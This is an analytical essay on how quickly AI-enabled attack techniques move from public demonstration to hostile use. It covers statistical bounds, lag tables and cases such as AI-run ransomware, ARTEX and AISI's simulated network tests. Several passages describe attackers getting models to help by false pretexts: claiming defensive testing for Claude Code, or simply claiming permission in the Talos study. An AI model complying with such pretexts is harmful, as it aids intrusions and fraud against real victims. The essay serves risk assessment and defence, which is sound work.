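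In its *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic goes further and assumes, as a precaution, that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. But specialists who tried to plan attacks with it found calculations that were off by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

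There are no results yet from a comparably large laboratory trial of models this capable. Anyone who cites the 5.2 percent figure as reassurance about today's models is relying on results from models more than a year old.

### What quiet years can prove

Whatever the explanation, people often treat the absence of attacks as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. A short calculation shows how much it can support. Suppose attacks using a technique occur at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is:

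P(no attacks) = e^(−rn)

Setting the probability of no events in n years to 5 percent and solving for the annual rate r gives 2.996/n, which statisticians round to 3/n and call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a quiet period this long would happen less than 5 percent of the time. After 25 quiet years the upper bound is 3/25, so a rate of about 12 percent a year is still consistent with having seen no events.

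The bound is looser for the newer warnings.

| Work | Published | Quiet years by December 2026 | Upper bound, in attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | 2001 | 25.8 | 0.12 |
| Poliovirus | 2002 | 24.4 | 0.12 |
| H5N1 in ferrets | 2012 | 14.5 | 0.21 |
| Horsepox | 2018 | 8.9 | 0.34 |
| Drug-design model | 2022 | 4.8 | 0.63 |

These are the highest rates consistent with the lack of known cases, and the true rates could be close to zero. If all five techniques had the same rate, combining their 78 years without a known case would give an upper bound of about 4 percent a year for each. But there is little reason to think that a bird flu experiment and a list of molecules are equally tempting to misuse.

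A long period without attacks is good evidence that attacks are not frequent, but it reveals little about how rare they are. At a rate of 10 percent a year, 25 years would pass without an attack only 8 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent of the time at a rate of 1 percent. An attack-free period of that length is therefore about 9.5 times more probable at the lower rate. But at a rate of 0.1 percent it would occur 98 percent of the time, so it barely helps to distinguish one attack a century from one a millennium, a difference that matters a great deal for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

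The rule also depends on doubtful assumptions, the first of which is that the rate is constant. If the rate had doubled every five years as DNA became cheaper and methods spread, the same 25 quiet years would be consistent with a current rate as high as about 43 percent a year, because most of those years would come from a time when attacks were unlikely.

Another assumption is that somebody would notice an attack. In 1984 followers of a religious movement in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning by contaminating restaurant salad bars. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and learned that the poisoning was deliberate only about a year later, when the group fell apart. If investigators recognised only half of all attacks, the bound after 25 years would double to 24 percent a year.

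Years without an attack under DNA screening and restricted laboratories are evidence of the risk with those precautions in place, so they don't justify removing the precautions. They also don't prove that the precautions worked. The horsepox research escaped the US research rules and no attack followed, which suggests that those particular rules were not what prevented one.

Counting person-years instead of calendar years shows how AI could change the risk. If 10,000 people earn a relevant doctorate each year for 25 years, they accumulate roughly 3 million person-years in which they could do harm. Even if none of them attacks anyone in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one attack per million person-years. If AI gave comparable ability to 5 million more people who were no more malicious, the same bound would be about five attacks a year. The real number might be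 zero, but the scientists' record is too short to establish that.

### A warning that came true in stages

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, before the US State Department told Wilson's group to take them down. Australian police printed one of the pistols for a test, and it burst when they fired it. An examiner at the time could fairly have called the Liberator a proof of concept that endangered the shooter as much as the target.

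The Liberator has played almost no part in crime, but hobbyists kept improving the technique. In 2019 a man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, carried homemade guns with some printed parts. The guns jammed repeatedly, but he killed two people. The following year a pseudonymous designer released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun meant for countries where people cannot easily buy gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have used it in combat, and police in several countries have seized copies from criminals and extremists. In December 2024 police arrested a man over the killing of a health insurance executive in New York and said he was carrying a partly printed pistol.

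About six years passed between the Liberator, a fragile demonstration, and a deadly attack involving printed parts, and seven before there was a design that people trusted in a fight. Someone who had studied only the Liberator would not have expected either development.

The 2013 warnings about printed guns got the general direction right but missed on the details. Much of the alarm was about all-plastic guns that could pass through metal detectors, but later designs became dependable largely because their makers gave up on all-plastic guns and combined printed parts with metal ones. Printed guns have also mattered most where ordinary guns are hard to get, much as game pirates turned to hypervisors once their usual methods stopped working.

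Differences in feedback probably explain much of the contrast between printed guns and biology. When a printed gun fails, its owner can usually see what broke, try again the same day, and then tell thousands of other hobbyists. According to Second Thoughts, cultures in an improvised biology laboratory would fail, and the person might not understand why for weeks, if ever. Software is more like the gun, because the error message from a crash often shows the line at fault, and a language model can suggest a correction within seconds. The long uneventful period after the biological warnings is therefore a poor guide to how long crude AI malware will stay crude.

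### Early warnings about AI

Three early warnings about AI misuse are old enough to compare with what happened. The first accompanied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

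The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time. Delaying the full release probably isn't what made it harmless, because no wave of abuse followed that release either. GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a fraudster. Criminals and propagandists took up text generation once better models arrived, so, as with the Liberator, a forecast of misuse would have been wrong about GPT-2 itself but right about its successors.

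*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 authors from universities, research groups and OpenAI, looked about five years ahead at threats to computers, physical safety and politics. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. Many of its digital and political examples have since occurred, including personalised phishing and cloned voices. Automated hacking has also arrived, but mostly after the five years had passed. The physical examples have been less accurate. For instance, there is no known case similar to its scenario of a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a ministry.

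The third warning came from University College London in 2020. Researchers there asked 31 people from universities, companies and government to rank 20 possible AI crimes by how harmful, profitable, achievable and hard to stop they would be. Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest. The six crimes of highest concern also included tailored phishing, AI-written fake news, large-scale blackmail and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons.

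| Warning | Came true by 2026 | No known case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Misuse of later language models for fraud and propaganda | A serious attack that depended on GPT-2 |
| *Malicious Use* (2018) | Personalised phishing, cloned voices and, later than expected, automated hacking | Assassination by a service robot |
| University College London (2020) | Impersonation, tailored phishing, fake news and AI-assisted extortion | A driverless car used as a weapon |

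The warnings scored well, but they were easy to fulfil. None gave a probability, and "criminals will use AI for phishing" comes true if even one criminal does so. A forecaster who had listed every crime that involves writing or talking would have scored nearly as well.

The London ranking also did not order crimes by how likely they were. The group placed AI-written fake reviews, which have since become commonplace, among the crimes of lowest concern because it expected them to do little damage, not because it expected them to be rare. It placed hacking by systems that learn in the middle, which now looks too low. None of the 20 entries was specifically about fake sexual images of real people, although these were already the most common kind of deepfake in 2020.

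## Measuring the time from AI demonstration to hostile use

Most early warnings about AI misuse gave no dates, so it is hard to tell whether an unfulfilled one was wrong or only early. Measuring the lag between a technique's first public demonstration and its first confirmed operational use can help with the next warning. If earlier AI techniques took two or three years, an examiner with a new prototype has a rough idea of how long to keep watching.

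Measuring the lag requires three dates for each technique. The first is the date of the first public demonstration, when outsiders could learn that the technique worked, however crudely. The second is the first confirmed use, which requires a real victim and evidence that AI did the part of the attack attributed to it. The third is the first repeated use, in a separate attack and preferably by a different attacker, because an attacker may try a technique once and give it up. Choosing these dates involves judgement, and a different choice can change the lag by years.

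### Malware and hacking

In March 2023 the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that records what people type. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports that BlackMamba had ChatGPT write some of its functions while it was running and kept that code only in memory. The first confirmed use of malware that calls an AI model came 27 months later, in June 2025, when Google found APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The Nx attackers used developers' own AI assistants to attack them that August, so the technique had a second user within about two months.

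The true lag may be much shorter than 27 months. MalTerminal contains a retired OpenAI endpoint, which suggests that somebody had written AI-calling malware by November 2023, within eight months of BlackMamba. Nobody has reported a victim, but records of an attack from that autumn would reduce the lag to eight months or less.

In August 2025, PromptLock demonstrated ransomware run by AI. The first reported attack of this kind is JadePuffer, which Clark (2026) described in *JADEPUFFER* for the security company Sysdig on 1 July 2026. The attacker entered through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A language model then searched that server for passwords, attacked a separate company database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

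Clark's evidence that a model was carrying out the attack is good. The attack consisted of more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. When one login failed, the attacker's system made a specific, correct repair 31 seconds later. It also acted on ordinary written text on the target that a conventional scanner would have ignored.

JadePuffer's ransom note appeared on a real company's database, although the program was crude in ways that would normally suggest a demonstration. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so even a victim who paid could not get the records back. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. PromptLock's ransom note also had an address that seemed unlikely to belong to its makers, which in that case was a sign that the program was research. Clark could not tell whether the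 model had repeated JadePuffer's address from its training data or the attacker controlled it, since the wallet is live and has received about 46 bitcoin.

Aaron Walton points out in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human, apparently not a skilled one, still directed the model in this "AI-run" attack. Clark does not know where the attacker got the database password, so a person may have supplied it. Clark gives no date for the attack but mentions sessions weeks apart, so it began no later than June 2026, about ten months after PromptLock.

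The same operator returned within three weeks with a much better program. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 types of file, including AI models and training data. It encrypts its file encryption key with a public key, as Young and Yung had proposed in 1996, so the attacker could now restore a paying victim's files. An assessment of the operator based on the first attack, in which the key was lost, would already have been out of date.

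This is a doubtful case of repeated use. The attacker went back to the same Langflow server. Clark's first report mentions a file saved inside a "jail" and logged as captured, which suggests that Sysdig was running the server as a decoy. The first attack still had a real victim because the database was elsewhere, but the second may not have had one.

AI-developed exploits are harder to date. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent using GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. If the criminals' zero-day script that Google reported in May 2026 counts as hostile use, the lag is 25 months, but Google may have stopped that attack before it started. The same Google Threat Intelligence Group report describes attackers practising. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws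 and check exploits for them, and other attackers used AI agents with deliberately vulnerable test machines.

The AI system exploit_agent, found on the exposed server whose discovery Google announced in November 2026, meets the stricter standard. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held victims' data and scripts for removing rival attackers' web shells, which a researcher's test machine would not need. The lag, counted to the date of Google's announcement, is 31 months.

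Riley also describes a possible earlier case. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign began that reached hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe its exploits came from a language model. If they are right, the lag between demonstration and hostile use is a couple of months shorter, and exploit_agent counts as repeated use rather than first use.

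The choice of demonstration matters most for AI-run intrusions, in which a model carries out most of a break-in. In September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that later became Recorded Future's only Level 4 case. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. They had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so a person had to check its results.

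In July 2023 Happe and Cito published one of the first experiments with autonomous hacking, in which they connected a model to a single vulnerable machine and let it try to gain full control. The lag from that experiment to hostile use is 26 months. Incalmo, a later prototype that Happe and colleagues discuss, appeared in January 2025 and could work its way through a whole network. Measured from Incalmo, the lag is only eight months. The longer figure is more useful to somebody examining a crude artifact, because the early experiment is closer to what they have. The dates below therefore start from the earliest working demonstration, however limited.

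By May 2026 Google had also seen a suspected Chinese group use two AI agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. May 2026 is therefore a reasonable date for the first repeated use. A looser definition would start with the extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a month before it detected GTG-1002.

### Fraud and impersonation

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, two researchers from the company ZeroFOX presented a program that read people's Twitter posts and wrote each of them a tailored phishing message. In their tests, at least 30 percent of recipients clicked. The first solid public evidence of attackers using language models for such messages came 90 months later, in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models to draft material that seemed meant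 for phishing.

The time from demonstration to confirmed hostile use probably overstates the real delay, because no one could confirm such use until AI companies began publishing what they saw in their own account records. But attackers had little reason to use the models of 2016. The confirmed cases came 15 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Voice cloning reached criminals sooner. Adobe demonstrated software in November 2016 that could produce new speech in a person's voice from about 20 minutes of recordings. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a call that seemed to come from his boss in Germany. The company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software. Nobody has published a recording, so the caller may have been a human mimic. If the insurer was right, the lag from demonstration to hostile use was 28 months. In early 2020 a bank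 manager approved transfers of about $35 million after a similar call, according to investigators in the United Arab Emirates.

Live video took much longer, with a lag of 85 months. In March 2016 researchers showed Face2Face, which let an actor control another person's face in a video as it played. In April 2023 a man in China sent 4.3 million yuan to a video caller who looked like his friend, and police said the caller had used AI to swap faces. In the most famous case, an employee of the engineering company Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million in January 2024 after a video meeting with fake colleagues. That case may not count as live video, because Hong Kong police thought the colleagues were recordings. A better example of repeated use is a romance scam that used live face swaps, over which Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in October 2024.

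Election deepfakes were also slow to arrive, and they did less than people had feared. A fake video of Barack Obama, made to warn the public about deepfakes, appeared in April 2018. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them to skip the primary. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The lag measures only the time until a technique's first hostile use, so a short lag is not evidence that the technique did much damage.

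### WormGPT, DeepLocker and adversarial inputs

WormGPT was a chatbot without safety rules that went on sale to criminals in summer 2023. It used an open model that was already two years old, and its maker shut it down that August after a journalist identified him. Other sellers reused the name. A later product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a custom AI for attackers, but Tom's Hardware reports that it passed requests to existing commercial models such as Gemini.

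These products did not establish a market for specially built criminal models, mainly because misusing an ordinary model gave better results. As with Blue Pill, an easier method was available. An analyst who concluded from WormGPT's poor quality that criminals would get little from language models would have been badly wrong. WormGPT has no lag to measure, since its maker built it for criminals from the start.

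IBM researchers presented DeepLocker in August 2018. They hid ransomware inside a video-conferencing program and used a neural network to keep it locked until the camera captured a particular person's face. An analyst could not extract the attack without knowing whose face would unlock it. No one is publicly known to have used DeepLocker against a real victim.

Attackers already had a simpler way to do what DeepLocker did. Gauss, spy malware that Kaspersky reported in 2012, contained a section that would unlock only on a computer with a particular configuration, and researchers never managed to open it. But DeepLocker was designed to avoid discovery, so the lack of known attacks using it is weaker evidence than usual that none have occurred.

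Adversarial inputs are images, files or other data altered so that an AI system misjudges them. The academic method, known since December 2013, uses gradients, calculations of how each small change to the input would affect the system's output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. The attackers had used techniques such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which require no mathematics.

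The measured delay depends on how broadly the technique is defined. People fool AI systems every day, including with the false stories that attackers tell chatbots. But after 13 years, there is still no well-known attack on real victims that depended on gradients.

### Why unused techniques belong in the calculation

The table gives the dates, with lags in whole months up to December 2026.

| Technique | First demonstration | First confirmed use | First repeated use | Lag |
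|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run ransomware | August 2025 | By June 2026 | None confirmed | 10 |
| AI-run intrusion | July 2023 | September 2025 | By May 2026 | 26 |
| AI-calling malware | March 2023 | June 2025 | August 2025 | 27 |
| Voice-clone fraud | November 2016 | March 2019 | Early 2020 | 28 |
| AI-developed exploits | April 2024 | November 2026 | None confirmed | 31 |
| Election deepfakes | April 2018 | September 2023 | January 2024 | 65 |
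| Live face swaps in fraud | March 2016 | April 2023 | October 2024 | 85 |
| AI-tailored phishing | August 2016 | February 2024 | February 2024 | 90 |
| Malware locked to a face (DeepLocker) | August 2018 | None known | None known | Over 100 |
| Adversarial inputs using gradients | December 2013 | None known | None known | Over 156 |

The last two lags are right-censored, meaning that we know only their minimum length. DeepLocker's method, for example, has gone unused for 100 months so far, and attackers may never adopt it. Leaving such cases out makes lags look shorter than they are. The eight completed lags average 45 months, but the average of all ten would be 62 months if attackers adopted both remaining techniques tomorrow.

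Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each case for as long as somebody has been watching it. Here it estimates S(t), the share of techniques still unused t months after their demonstration:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each lag up to t at which attackers first used a technique has one bracket. In each bracket, d is the number of techniques they first used at that lag, and n is the number that had been public for at least that long and were still unused just before it.

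At 10 months, attackers had used one technique out of ten, so the share unused falls to 0.9. At 26 months they used one of the remaining nine, which lowers the share to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 at 31 months and 0.2 at 90 months, where the share stays because no first use has been recorded at a longer lag. The estimated median lag is therefore 31 months.

That median is too sensitive to individual techniques to rely on heavily. Suppose we add one more technique, first shown 30 months ago and still unused. It counts in the first four brackets and then drops out, because it has been observed for only 30 months. The share unused at 31 months rises from 0.5 to 0.53, so the median more than doubles, from 31 months to 65, the next lag in the table. Adding an unused technique first shown six months ago would change nothing, because it would drop out before the first bracket.

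The ten techniques are not a random sample, because they come from demonstrations that people still discuss, which creates the same bias as in the eight older cases. Even if they were, the share unused after 31 months could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Oesch and colleagues mention other prototypes that could have been included, such as RatGPT, from August 2023, which hid an attacker's commands in traffic to a public chatbot. Microsoft found malware hiding commands in traffic to an OpenAI service in July 2025, a lag of 23 months.

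The time from first use to repeated use is more consistent. In the six cases with a date for repeated use, it came within 18 months, and the median was six months. Some of that consistency may come from investigators looking harder after a first case. Still, a confirmed attack seems to be a much better reason than a demonstration to expect more attacks soon.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

At first sight, the lags between demonstration and hostile use seem to have shortened sharply. The median completed lag is 75 months for techniques first shown before 2020 and 26.5 months for those first shown since 2023.

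Much of this difference was unavoidable, for the same reason as in the Zero Day Clock. BlackMamba appeared 45 months ago, so AI-calling malware could not yet have had a lag of 75 months.

A fairer test gives every technique the same amount of time, as Garrity did with software flaws. Three of the recent techniques have been public for at least 32 months, and attackers used all three within their first 32 months. They used only one of the six older techniques, voice cloning, within 32 months. The test has to exclude AI-run ransomware, which has been public for only half that time. Including it just because somebody has already used it would favour fast cases.

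If the period made no difference, the chance that all three recent techniques would be among the four fast ones is 6 in 126, or about 5 percent. That looks like fairly good evidence, but small changes in the assumptions would weaken it. With a limit of 30 months, AI-developed exploits would no longer count as fast, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided would rise to 23 percent. If the list is missing two unused prototypes from 2023 or early 2024, the chance with the 32-month limit rises to about 20 percent.

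Better detection could also make the lag appear to shrink over time. AI companies have published regular reports on misuse only since 2024, so an attacker who used a model in 2018 was much less likely to be noticed than one who did so in 2025. The measured lags would then be too long for older demonstrations and nearly right for newer ones.

The older demonstrations also came before the tools were good enough. The 2016 phishing program wasn't practical until models could write well, whereas anyone who read about PromptLock in 2025 could already rent a model capable of the same work. I think the lags have probably shortened for this reason, at least for techniques that need little besides a good general model. There is too little evidence to say by how much. JadePuffer's ten months is only one case, so it would be a mistake to plan as if that were now the typical lag.

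### ARTEX after its takedown

Hostile use can follow much sooner when somebody releases a finished tool. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) dates the release of ARTEX to 26 July 2026. Attackers were using it by the end of August, so the lag was about five weeks at most. AI-run intrusion had taken 26 months to go from a first experiment to an attack, but ARTEX's users only had to supply a goal and a connection to a model, most often a cheap Chinese one.

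Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and some of its intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. The harm from a breach at ConnectWise, which provides cloud backups, is less clear. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the breach "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins". YAC News, which credits Microsoft for the finding, also describes attempts. A victim count based on the *Threat Overview*'s wording could be too high by more than 2,000.

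The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, and an English translation appeared there the same day. By 24 November, other users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

The article also reports that researchers counted ARTEX's control panels across the internet, identifying them by the icon they all share. They found 8,427 panels between 1 June and 24 November, 90 percent of which first appeared after the takedown. The number of new panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the takedown.

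The Hacker News concludes that the takedown sped up ARTEX's spread. The count shows that the takedown failed to stop the spread, but not that the takedown caused the increase. The tool was new, its use was already growing, and news coverage of the attacks was drawing attention to it at the same time. Nobody knows how many panels would have appeared if the developer had left the tool online.

The figure of 8,427 is a count of internet addresses, not attackers. A panel that moved to another server was counted twice, and many panels belong to researchers or authorised testers. Half of the panels stayed reachable for no more than eight days, which may mean that many people only tried the tool out. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) found 1,465 exposed systems in early November. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth were running alongside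 other malicious tools. This is uncertain evidence of hostile use, because authorised testers use many of the same programs as criminals.

The copies have also begun to differ from the original. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 of them into 11 families, some with new names such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver. An investigator who searched only for "ARTEX" would miss the renamed families. People downloaded one package about 9,000 times before researchers revealed that it contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of users' computers.

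Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies of the Chinese security company's AI testing tool also remain available, even though ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version after attackers misused it. Revoking one API key would not stop ARTEX either, because each user has their own copy and uses their own model.

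## Judging what still holds the artifact back

ARTEX spread within weeks because it faced few obstacles, but most crude artifacts still lack something. The observed lags range from ten months to more than 13 years, so an examiner can estimate the wait better from what an artifact lacks than from those lags.

### Finding the limiting step

An AI-assisted attack depends on six things. The model has to be able to do the work, and the attacker needs affordable access to it and enough skill to direct it. The attack also has to reach victims, bring in money or some other benefit, and succeed before defenders respond. The limiting step is whichever of these holds the attack back most.

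To find the limiting step, the examiner can imagine perfecting each of the six in turn while leaving the others unchanged. Suppose a ransomware program gets into 2 percent of the companies its author targets, the model completes the attack in half of those, and 40 percent of the victims pay. The author then collects from 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent, of the targets. A perfect model would only double that, while getting into 20 percent of the companies would multiply it by ten, so delivery is the limiting step. Examiners rarely have such numbers in real cases, but they can often identify the main obstacle from rough guesses.

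An obstacle that stops an artifact from working may be easy to remove. MalTerminal cannot work as it stands because OpenAI retired the endpoint it calls, but its author could fix that by changing one address. For each obstacle, the examiner should therefore ask whether the next generation of models would remove it, a few hours of human work would, or neither would.

A limitation of the sample may not apply to its technique. A file that calls an outdated model cannot use a newer one unless someone edits the file or it automatically requests the latest release, as PROMPTFLUX did. Other people using the same technique can start with the newer model.

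### What models can do on their own

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has models attack them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished it too, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial plant.

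The Last Ones was weakly defended and contained a route that its designers had planted. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
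| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the more useful medians of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Either median cost is trivial for a criminal who demands more than $500,000 from a victim, as the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 did.

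The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network, but much weaker evidence of how it would get in or avoid being caught.

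AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because finishing a test doesn't show how much more a model could do. Both Astra models did original security research during the test, forming theories and building their own tools. AISI had not seen such research on its networks before.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware as targets, still found limits. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. An attack that needs a new flaw in a well-made product may still have to wait for a better model, but that is probably no longer true of a prototype that failed in 2025 because its model got lost halfway through an ordinary company network.

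The next generation of models is likely to help attackers even if no developer intends it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

### Estimating the wait for a better model

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a prototype needs a longer horizon than its model has, the wait is

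t = d × log₂(needed horizon / present horizon)

Here d is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A prototype that can do two-hour tasks but must do sixteen-hour ones needs an eightfold improvement, or three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 11 months.

The estimated wait depends heavily on which present horizon is used. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models already manage tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. If the sixteen-hour job resembles METR's tasks and the attacker can use one of those models, there is no wait. The 11 months apply if the attacker can get only weaker models, or if the job is so unlike METR's tasks that even the best model manages just two hours of it. An examiner who looks up the horizon of the model named in the file will learn about that sample, but will probably worry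 too little about the technique.

Even with the right starting point, the formula gives a forecast only if three assumptions hold, and each is doubtful.

The first assumption is that the trend continues at the same speed. The doubling time has changed, which is why the waits for the same three doublings differ.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Wait for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
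| METR, earlier estimate | 7 months | 21 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 11 months |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports both AISI figures. The second covers tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses METR's seven-month estimate, forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a recent training method takes up a large share of spending on computing. So far, people who expected steady progress have more often underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered that guess much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12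 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

That 12-hour figure had a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace METR measures. METR has since added harder tasks, but the problem remains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a consistent error in estimating how long people take on the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affects the present horizon but not the needed one, the 11-month wait could be between 6.5 and 15 months.

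The formula also assumes that the attack resembles the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Research at an AI company differs from an attack, so these ratios may not carry over. But if an examiner took the two-hour figure from a benchmark and the model's real horizon were 33 times shorter, the prototype would need five more doublings, or another 18 months.

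Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Much of hacking is also easy to check. For example, a stolen password either works or doesn't. It is harder to check automatically whether an accountant will believe a fake invoice, so this pattern of progress suits break-ins better than fraud.

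Finally, the formula assumes that ability is the only thing missing. An attack can't happen until every missing part is in place. If a good enough model is 11 months away but the attacker needs two years to find a way to reach victims, the attack is two years away, and it would still be two years away if the model came out tomorrow.

### Access to the model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and Thesis9 reports that the company reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. Such safeguards can keep the strongest models out of an attacker's reach for a while, but earlier ones have a poor record. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, read the prompts that attackers had typed into several commercial AI tools. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission,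 and the model complied. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which carried out the task. The models dated from August 2026 or earlier, so we can't judge from this study how well OpenAI's newest safeguards work.

Attackers can also wait for a capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier in tests of individual hacking skills, and a model released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

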